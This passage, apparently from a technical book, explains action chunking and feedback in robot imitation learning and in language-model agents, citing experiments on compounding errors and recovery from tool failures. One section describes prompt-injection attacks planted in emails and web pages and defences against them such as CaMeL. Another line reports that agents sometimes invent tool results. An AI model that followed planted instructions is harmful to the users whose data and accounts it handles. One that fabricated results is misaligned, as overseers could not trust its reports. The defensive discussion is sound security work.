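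Even with this much data, single-step policies failed almost completely on the two tasks tested, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions did well. Park and Levine suggest that about 25 may be the best length. Their standard simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so 25 actions last half a second.

They considered two explanations. The first is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the arm to a position the demonstrations do not cover, where the policy is likely to make a larger one. A policy that chooses a new action at every step has more opportunities to make these mistakes. The second is that demonstrators' actions depend on the past as well as the present scene. A person who has begun to approach a cup from the left will probably continue on that side, even if a single picture of the arm would fit either approach.

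A single-step policy cannot continue with an earlier plan because it receives only the current observation and stores no record of the plan, whereas an Atari player can fall back on a list of moves.

To test the second explanation, Park and Levine made the scripted demonstrator choose a new random plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on earlier ones. The gap between single-step and chunked policies narrowed but did not disappear, so dependence on earlier actions seems to explain only part of it.

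Some policies received the last 24 observations as well as the present one. These policies predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but performed worse when they controlled the arm. One possible reason is that successive actions are usually similar, so the network learns to repeat its last action instead of responding to the scene. Another is that a longer input is more likely to contain something the policy has not seen in training.

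### Acting on old observations

A delayed policy helps to separate the effects of a chunk. Like a single-step policy, it chooses a new action and receives feedback at every step, but it bases each action on an observation from several steps earlier.

Lazzati and colleagues tested such policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated LIBERO tasks. They found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. If the demonstrators had acted only on what they saw at that moment, the current observation would have predicted their actions at least as well.

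In one task, people using a robot arm to open a drawer paused when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to check its hold, and then pulled. Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps and the scene looks the same throughout. A single-step policy is trained on ten examples of waiting for every one of moving, so it learns to move with a probability of 1/11 at each step. Its pauses have the right average length, but a quarter end within three steps and about 15 per cent last at least 20 steps. A policy whose input includes the arm's approach to the handle can predict when the pause should end.

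These are the success rates that Lazzati and colleagues report for several sets of tasks, in per cent. The last column is for a policy that randomly chooses how old an observation to use at each step:

| Tasks | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
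| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks, so the advantage of chunks there comes from acting on an older observation, not from running open loop. The robot policies discussed earlier did much worse when their commands reached the arm late, but they had not trained with a delay. A policy trained with a delay learns which action will be right by the time the arm carries it out.

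A fixed delay was not enough on Robomimic, a second set of simulated tasks. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by treating a chunked policy as a group of predictors, one predicting an action from the present observation, another from the one before, and so on. Their errors partly differ. Choosing among these predictors at random recovered most or all of the advantage of chunks. Combining several separately trained networks helped further, raising success on the Transport task from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent.

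The pattern was similar on a real arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put a piece of sushi in a cup. Each policy ran 50 times per task. Single-step policies did poorly and policies with a fixed delay did better, but only those with random delays matched or outperformed chunked policies on all three tasks.

However, these experiments used only 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies matched chunked ones only after the researchers grouped the actions into fives. People may revise visually guided movements only 2 to 10 times a second, in which case many successive commands in a fast recording would belong to a single decision. This could explain why random delays helped in Park and Levine's faster simulation, but not as much as chunks did.

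### How feedback can make errors grow

Dependence on the past does not fully explain Lazzati and colleagues' results either. Chunks also helped considerably on some LIBERO tasks where a single-step policy could predict the demonstrations about as well as a delayed one. Errors must therefore have grown differently once the policies controlled the arm.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that such errors can grow exponentially even if the dynamics are open-loop stable and the expert's own corrections also shrink errors. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic single-step policy. It describes the worst case, so such a policy need not fail. Earlier work had found much slower growth for discrete choices, such as words or chess moves.

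The proof uses two versions of a task that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Corrections that stabilise one version destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert.

The cart in the trough shows how this can happen. The slope removes a tenth of any error per step. If the expert kept the cart exactly on the line in every demonstration, the demonstrations would not show how to respond to an error, and the policy might learn to push the cart away from the line by a fifth of the error. If the policy measures the error at every step, each step multiplies the error by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The error then grows as it did on the ridge, where 1 mm became 13.8 m in 100 steps.

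Now suppose the policy plans in chunks and wrongly expects the slope to remove three tenths of the error per step. With its own push in the wrong direction, it expects the error to shrink by a tenth per step, so it plans smaller and smaller pushes. After i steps of a chunk, the actual error is

e(i) = e(0) · (0.9ⁱ + 0.2 · i · 0.9ⁱ⁻¹).

The error rises by about a quarter over the first five steps and then falls, because the trough removes error faster than the shrinking pushes add it. It drops below its starting value at step 13. After 100 steps, an initial error of 1 mm grows to 8.2 cm with chunks of five actions and to 3.2 mm with chunks of ten, but shrinks to 0.13 mm with chunks of 20.

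Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general result of this kind. They assume that if two runs start a distance D apart and receive the same actions, the distance after t steps is at most C · ρᵗ · D, where ρ is less than 1. They also assume that the policy would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly expects, even if these differ from the real ones. Errors then stay under control if the robot executes chunks longer than

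log(B) / log(1/ρ),

where B depends on C and on how sharply the policy reacts to a change in what it observes. If errors shrink by 1 per cent per step instead of 10, the required length is about ten times as great.

Under this theorem, the robot must execute the chunk, because predicting 20 actions but using only the first gives no protection. The researchers found the same in a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success, even though the policy received the complete state of the simulation.

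Lazzati and colleagues proved that delay can give similar protection to chunking. Their worst-case factor for a single-step policy doubles at every step, reaching about 10³⁰ over 100 steps. For chunks of k actions, or a delay of k steps, the factor is about (k + 1)^(100/k), or 2,601 if k is 50. A delayed policy acts on an older observation, made when less error had accumulated, so the observation is more like those in the demonstrations. In the trough, a delay of seven steps would be enough, because the policy's push allows for the error having shrunk since the observation and is therefore less than half as strong.

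Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system they had designed to be difficult to imitate. Errors grew rapidly under a standard single-step policy and less under policies that used chunks of four or eight actions. Taking no action or acting at random caused larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy because the stable dynamics kept those errors from accumulating.

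Neither chunks nor delays can solve the problem if the dynamics are unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations will then make exponential errors in the worst case.

A robot arm's stability usually depends on another feedback loop. The policy specifies where the hand should go, and fast controllers measure the joints and drive them towards that position. Zhang and colleagues point out that these controllers can make the system the policy commands open-loop stable. As with the Saturn V and the robot that walked with sine waves, a higher level can run a script because a lower level corrects errors.

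### Measuring how errors grow

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested this assumption on 12 simulated tasks. For each of many states, he slightly changed the first action and replayed the rest of the recorded actions unchanged. The changes were random but typical in size of a trained policy's errors. He then compared the result with an undisturbed run by fitting

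log(deviation after j steps) = constant + λ · j.

The deviation grows when λ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. λ is 0.095 for the cart on the ridge, 0 for the cart on the flat floor, and −0.105 for the cart in the trough. Goyal called a state unstable only if the deviation, at the fitted rate, would at least double over the measuring window, and stable only if it would shrink by at least half. The rate also had to be statistically clear. He counted all other states as unresolved.

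He measured deviations over 24 steps and then refitted many of the same runs over only their first eight. These are some of the results, as percentages of states along the demonstrations:

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
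| Hang up a tool | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Open a drawer | 2.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 19.3 | 77.3 |
| Turn on a tap | 1.0 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 84.5 |

Across all the tasks, including runs controlled by trained policies, at most 5.5 per cent of states were stable over 24 steps, and between 3 and 31 per cent were unstable. Over eight steps, less than 7 per cent were stable and between 40 and 85 per cent were unstable. Deviations typically grew during the first few steps and then levelled off. Part of the early growth may be due to the time the arm needs to carry out the wrong command.

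An unresolved state could still be stable, since a deviation that shrank by 2 per cent per step would satisfy the theorem's assumption without halving in 24 steps. But the median rate was positive for every task, equivalent to deviations growing by about 15 to 87 per cent over 24 steps. Most states therefore resemble the flat floor or a very gentle ridge, where a short chunk can succeed if the task tolerates some error.

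One possible reason is that the commands are relative. If each command moves the hand a set distance from its current position, earlier position errors remain. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this effect in FAST, a method of encoding robot movements. FAST reproduced individual actions to within 1 mm, but the hand drifted by about 40 mm over an episode. A high-speed controller can make each small movement accurately without removing the accumulated error.

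Goyal then repeated the test with a trained policy replanning at every step. Both runs in each pair used the same random numbers, so they differed only in the initial error. Replanning often stopped the deviation from growing, but rarely made it shrink. At the main threshold, each task had only 3 to 88 clearly stable states and hundreds of others. There were almost no states where the deviation clearly grew without replanning and clearly shrank with it.

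These results suggest that many learned policies correct errors poorly, but the measurements do not directly show whether the robot completes its task. It may be sensible to leave a harmless deviation uncorrected, as people did when the experimenters pushed their hands along a wide target. Some learned policies can clearly recover from errors, like the one in *Let It Be Simple* that rescued another policy's failing grasps.

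Goyal also trained networks to predict whether an error would grow during a chunk, using camera images and the arm's own position. The predictions ranged from weak to good, depending on the task. A reliable predictor could help a robot decide when to look again, but looking sooner would only help if the policy could make the right correction.

### Feedback within a chunk

A chunked policy cannot react to a change until the next chunk, however well it has learned to correct errors. A policy that predicts movements as a series of symbols often has to produce all the symbols for a chunk before the arm can move. Dong and colleagues designed a code that releases each action as soon as its symbols are complete, so the policy can receive a new measurement after every action and use it for the rest of the chunk.

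They compared policies using the same code with and without this feedback. Both versions trained by trial and error under the disturbances they would face in the test:

| Disturbance | Measure | Without feedback within chunks | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loads, damping and friction | Tasks completed | 64.7% | 79.0% |
| A push on the gripper every second | Objects grasped | 87.2% | 94.0% |
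| Moving objects and basket | Objects grasped | 27.6% | 46.2% |

When the arm carried a heavy load, its joint controllers followed their commands less accurately. These controllers correct only in proportion to the error, so they left a gap between the commanded and measured positions. The policy with feedback could detect this gap and made its remaining commands larger.

Feedback helped most with the moving objects, which followed random paths that nobody could have predicted before the chunk began. They travelled at 18 to 30 centimetres per second, so an object could be 9 to 15 centimetres from its old position after half a second. Even with feedback, the policy grasped fewer than half of them. It also received measured object positions or arm states directly, which is easier than working them out from camera images.

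The policies without feedback during a chunk grasped 87.2 per cent of the objects despite the pushes. They had trained with those pushes and could correct their course between chunks, and the joint controllers ran throughout. The comparison therefore measures only the value of extra feedback during a chunk.

### Replanning without changing course

Dong and colleagues also added feedback at an earlier stage, when the computer converts a planned movement into symbols. Suppose the code can represent only movements of 0 or 10 mm, and the plan contains three movements of 3.4 mm. Rounding them separately gives 0, 0 and 0, leaving the hand 10.2 mm short. Their encoder adds the remaining error to the next movement before rounding, so it produces 0, 10 and 0 and ends within 0.2 mm of the plan. This corrects errors caused by the code, but it cannot detect a push on the real arm.

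More frequent feedback during execution has drawbacks, because each new prediction takes time and successive predictions may disagree. For example, if an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy that chooses afresh at every step may keep switching between them, while one that executes a chunk of actions before choosing again keeps the arm to one side for a while.

Real-time chunking starts a new plan before the old chunk has ended. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (Vaaler, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that steers the new plan towards the previous one, so that the movement continues smoothly. The robot can react sooner, but Dong and colleagues point out that reacting at every step would require the policy to predict overlapping chunks repeatedly.

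Vaaler and colleagues built a policy that can replan at every step. It takes the previous plan, moves it forward by one action and mixes in random noise. If p is a planned action and n is the noise, the starting point for the corresponding new action is

s · p + (1 − s) · n.

In their experiments, s is 0.5 for recent actions and falls to 0 at the end of the plan. A network then uses the latest observations to turn this noisy plan into a new one. Because the early part of the plan contains less noise, the arm tends to continue what it has begun, while later movements can change more freely. The network can respond quickly because it needs only one pass, whereas similar methods often need several.

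Vaaler and colleagues report smoother, more responsive control and better results than their comparison methods in static and changing scenes. Their tests included picking objects from a real conveyor belt. This design keeps the continuity between movements that chunks provide, while letting the arm respond to new information before a chunk ends.

However, switching between plans is probably not the main reason single-step policies fail. Lazzati and colleagues found that their policies rarely had several clearly different ways of continuing, yet chunks still improved the policies' performance a great deal.

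### Learning to use feedback

The single-step policies in Park and Levine's experiments received a new observation before every action and still failed. They had not learned to use this feedback well. More data of the same kind did not solve this, even though the scripted demonstrations included occasional mistakes and recoveries.

One remedy is to show the policy more systematically how to recover. In the method Zhang and colleagues studied, a computer adds small random errors to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out. It records the actions the expert intended, so the policy does not learn to copy the errors. For the cart in the trough, the errors would push it off the line, and the demonstrations would then show which way to steer back.

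Under certain smoothness assumptions, training a policy on demonstrations in which the expert corrects for disturbances can provably keep errors from growing exponentially, even if the dynamics are unstable without control, as long as the expert's corrections make errors shrink. Some demonstrations should remain undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones may learn a slightly shifted course. In a simulation of a running two-legged body, HalfCheetah, this simple method did about as well as more complicated ones that repeatedly collect new corrections from the expert. It also improved single-step control in the tool-hanging task.

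Another remedy is to let the policy practise in varied scenes. Dong and colleagues trained policies on standard LIBERO demonstrations, in which the basket was always on the left, so the policies learned to move left wherever the basket stood. They completed only about 5 per cent of tasks when the objects and the basket started in random places. After training by trial and error in such scenes, most versions that used the new code completed about 93 per cent.

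## Language-model agents: planning first or acting step by step

A language-model agent is a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, combined with tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a program that runs code. Like a robot arm that moves in chunks, it can plan more or fewer actions before checking their results.

### A closed loop around fixed weights

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output, and they stay the same while the agent works on a task. The agent can still respond to events because the model's input changes. Suppose a user asks for last year's sales total, and the model outputs a request to open a file. The harness, the software around the model, tries to open it and gets the error "file not found". The harness adds the request and the error to the context, the text the model receives as input, and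 runs the model again. The model then outputs a request to list the files in the folder, which it would have had no reason to do if the file had opened.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, express this formally. Leaving out rewards, the history before action t is

h(t) = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o(t)),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The policy π gives the probability π(a | h(t)) of each possible next action. The weights fix π, but h(t) grows with every step. A thermostat also applies a fixed rule to a changing input, though its input is only the present temperature.

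Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call the model itself open loop, because it receives only what the harness puts into its context and remembers nothing else between steps. They attribute recovery from errors to the harness, not the model. The harness does affect performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another, while six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. But recovery also depends on the model, which must produce a sensible next action after the harness delivers an error message.

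### Whole plans and single steps

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which a model writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. A plan-and-execute agent instead writes a complete list of steps from the user's request, which software or a cheaper model then carries out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes hybrids, some of which make a new plan when a step fails, while others plan the main steps in advance but use ReAct within each one.

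According to the guide, planning once takes less computation than reasoning at every step, but an early failure can make the rest of the plan useless. A ReAct agent, which reasons at every step, can change direction but doesn't plan far ahead. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) says that a ReAct agent can also get stuck repeating the same failed action, even though it receives feedback each time.

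Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, compared the two approaches on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds. When planning first, a model read a full description and wrote out every step. When acting step by step, it could either inspect the situation or carry out an action. Software checked each action against a hidden formal model of the task, and a single impossible action ended the run. These are the success rates on the 40 tasks that had a solution, in per cent:

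| Model | Plan written directly | Plan written after reasoning | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 |

Planning first was also cheaper, at an average of $0.007 per run against $0.031.

In principle, an agent that acts step by step need never do worse than one that plans first, because it can write a whole plan after reading the task and carry it out without looking again. An Atari player can likewise ignore the screen and play a list of moves. The step-by-step agents therefore did worse because of how they used this freedom. They inspected the situation before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and in 58 per cent of the runs in which they acted at all, they never inspected it. Since each action returned only an acknowledgement, they were mostly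 running open loop, and without a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think that committing to single actions too early probably caused the gap.

The experiment separates choosing one action at a time from using feedback, two things people often treat as the same. It does not measure how well feedback helps models correct mistakes, because each run ended at the first impossible action and nothing in the tasks changed unexpectedly. The four models were also old and lacked the training in long reasoning that later models have.

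Other comparisons favour neither approach so clearly. *Prefix Executability* (2026) tested both on airline and retail tasks, along with a hybrid that acts step by step with a plan in its context. The hybrid completed the most tasks with GPT-5.4 (51 per cent), while planning first completed the most with GPT-4.1 (also 51 per cent). With Llama-4, all three completed 18 per cent. The differences may be due to chance.

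*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) reports results on ten physical tasks, such as putting a bag in a red container. A hybrid of ReAct and a classical planning program completed all ten. ReAct with a check on its plans completed seven, ReAct alone five, and the planning program alone three. Ten tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and ReAct alone completed all three tasks that the checked version failed.

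### When tools fail

The argument for acting step by step is that the agent can respond to surprises, so a fair test has to include some. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made a chosen tool fail in one of four ways. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock, and the fault either affected only the first call or was permanent. The faults were the same for every model.

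The researchers ran each test with an ordinary prompt and again with a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover. These are two models' success rates, in per cent:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Error message, first call only | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
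| Wrong result, first call only | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

The fourth row, where the first call returns a wrong result, is the most revealing. To recover, the agent doesn't need a new plan. It only has to doubt the number it has just read and call the tool again. Both models nearly always failed to do this without a warning. The warning raised Gemini's success rate more than sixfold with the same weights and tools, so Gemini could often detect the fault but did not normally look for it.

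Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault, whether by trying again, using another tool or rightly giving up. Across nine models with the warning, the average recovery rate for faults that gave an error message was 81 per cent when the fault was brief and 38 per cent when it was permanent. For faults that gave wrong results, the rates were about 28 per cent for brief faults and 18 per cent for permanent ones. Among the six models with published sizes, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in tasks completed when nothing went wrong, but only 5 points in recovery.

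*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar division with other agents, which passed about 92 per cent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly but only 48 per cent of those in which it returned bad data. But *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even when the error is in their context.

A plan-first agent would pass a wrong value to its next step without checking it. An agent that reads every result but accepts whatever looks plausible does the same. It uses feedback to correct itself when it gets an error message, but rarely otherwise.

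### Ninety-nine per cent per step

Even a small error rate limits how long an agent can work without correction. Suppose it performs each step correctly with probability p and any error ruins the run. After n steps, a fraction pⁿ of its runs are still free of errors, so half have failed when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. If feedback repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 ruins the run, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many.

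The benefit falls quickly when repairs are less reliable. If an agent repaired its own errors as often as the warned models recovered from brief tool faults, it would reach about 370 steps when errors produce a message, but only about 95 when they produce a plausible wrong result.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the same formula and its two assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and the agent does not correct itself. The 693-step figure relaxes the second assumption but keeps the first.

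### Errors that lead to more errors

They then tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent per turn to produce this result, which is higher than the first-turn rate, so the rate must have risen during the run.

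To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no mistakes, very large models were almost perfect on turn 100. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate they became, and making the models larger did not help. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers, another one may be likely.

This makes runs fail sooner even when an agent is good at repairs. Suppose it still repairs nine errors in ten, but each failed attempt stays in its context and adds one percentage point to its error rate, so that the rate is 1 per cent at first, 2 per cent after one error and 3 per cent after two. Half of its runs then fail within about 240 steps instead of 693. The size of the increase is invented, but Sinha and colleagues measured a change in the same direction. They also found that models did better when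 their context contained only the most recent turns. This remedy works only for tasks in which older turns no longer matter.

Later training seems to have removed much of the problem. In the same study, versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate on turn 100 as ever, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they were ignoring old mistakes rather than correcting them. The accuracy measure also counts an update as correct if it adds the right number to a wrong total.

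The effect may be common in practical work. The researchers examined failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled it, depending on the test. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was.

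Data on tasks of different lengths also count against a constant failure rate, although they point the other way. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used results from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that they fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he abandoned this model after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. If T is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, Hamilton's curve for its success on a task of length t is

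S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but the estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. With k = 0.6, the predicted success rate at twice the length T is 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under a constant failure rate. At a tenth of T, it is 84 per cent, compared with 93 per cent.

The average failure rate across tasks can fall with length even if agents do not become more careful as they go. Averaging produces such a fall when each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. The average could therefore fall even if an agent erred more often after its own mistakes.

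### Correction without new information

A tool result gives the model information it did not have. A model can also reread its own answer, and in 2023 many researchers hoped this would be enough to correct its mistakes. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking GPT-4 to look for problems in its answers to school mathematics questions and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is a form of outside feedback.

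Rereading an answer can work in principle when checking it is easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct. But rereading cannot reveal whether a file still exists. In terms of Touchette and Lloyd's bound on control, further thought adds no new measurements of the world, though it can make better use of old ones.

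Training has helped with the first kind of problem. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for improving its answer on a second attempt. Before this training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on difficult mathematics problems by 11.2 percentage points, but afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

Merely asking a model to check its work is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running totals on each turn, some did better at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic to ReAct, a second call to the same model that judged each proposed action. The critic saw only the same history and could not inspect the situation itself. It never raised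 the success rate, and it used up some of the agent's limited number of calls. With the critic, 15 per cent of runs ended because they ran out of calls, compared with 0.6 per cent without it.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations count the correct answers that checking spoils as well as the errors it repairs. The earlier arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let r be the fraction of errors that a check repairs and f the fraction of correct steps that it spoils. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that a step ruins the run is

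0.01 · (1 − r) + 0.99 · f.

If r is 0.9 and f is 0.001, half of the runs fail within about 350 steps. If f is 0.01, half fail within about 63 steps, which is worse than the 69 steps without any checking. Errors are rare, so the check mostly examines correct steps, and even a small chance of spoiling each one can outweigh the repairs.

### Plans fixed for security

Some designers restrict feedback for security. Attackers can plant instructions in web pages, emails and files, and a model that reads them during a task may follow them as if they came from the user. A step-by-step agent can adapt because anything it reads can change its next action, but this also makes it vulnerable to such attacks. One remedy is to fix the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted.

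Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request and writes a computer program for the task without seeing untrusted text. The other can read such text, for instance to summarise an email, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each use of a tool against rules about where data may go. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel, the team reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

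A CaMeL program is not quite a fixed programme, because it can contain branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result of a tool call can select a branch already in the program but cannot add a new one. The agent can therefore use feedback about events that the planner foresaw. For example, the program can include a second choice of meeting room in case the first is full, but it has no suitable response if the whole building has closed and nobody foresaw it.

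The general plan-then-execute pattern in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* allows a ReAct agent to carry out each step. This restores some flexibility, but hostile text could then mislead the agent within a step, even though it could not change the main plan.

Events are much harder to foresee when an agent operates a computer through its screen. If each of ten screens could appear in three forms, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. A program would need only about 30 branches if every form led back to the same next step, but many more if later steps depended on earlier ones. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of work in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

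On OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop applications, this design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before choosing each action. It improved some small open models' performance by up to 19 per cent, so a weak model can gain more from writing out a careful plan than from being free to react. The design guarantees only that the agent stays within the program. A false reading of the screen can still send it down the wrong branch, much as false measurements caused Ariane 5 to steer off course.

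Fixing the plan in advance gives little protection if one agent passes untrusted text to another as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this weakness in groups of CaMeL agents and gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. Agents with separate channels completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest.

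Better planning cannot help with a request such as "do everything on the list in this email", because the steps are in the untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of plan-first designs. The user must either trust the email or do without the agent.

### Would the system adapt to a different world?

The weights of all these agents were fixed before their tasks began. Whether a fixed policy can be an agent depends on the definition. In an influential definition from *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

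Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat's "on" signal makes the room colder, and the thermostat keeps sending it as the room gets further from the set temperature. The thermostat has feedback but does not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

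They treat a policy from reinforcement learning in the same way. If a game's joystick had worked backwards during training, the policy would have learned to push it the other way. But if somebody reverses the joystick after training, a frozen policy will generally keep pushing it as before. In such a case, the adaptation happened during training, and the agent is the training process together with the policy it produces, not the policy alone.

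A language-model agent is harder to classify, because its weights can stay fixed while its behaviour changes within a single task. Suppose two of its tools, "archive" and "delete", swap effects. An agent that reads the results may notice after one call and use the other tool from then on. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The complete rule that turns histories into actions is the same, since it already contained this response, but the way the agent uses its tools in this task has changed. An agent following a list of steps written beforehand would keep calling "archive" and deleting files. The tests with faulty tools suggest that adaptation within a task is often weak when the change is unannounced.

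Under this definition, the answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A CaMeL program alone would not adapt to a change in what its tools do, but the program together with the model that wrote it might, if the model had a correct description of the tools before it started. By the same reasoning, a gunner with a gun is an agent, although an artillery shell in flight is not.

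A fixed policy could still be called goal-directed in Nagel's sense, since it can be persistent and plastic as long as its actions have the effects they had in training. But there may be nothing in it that would make it stop when its actions no longer have those effects.
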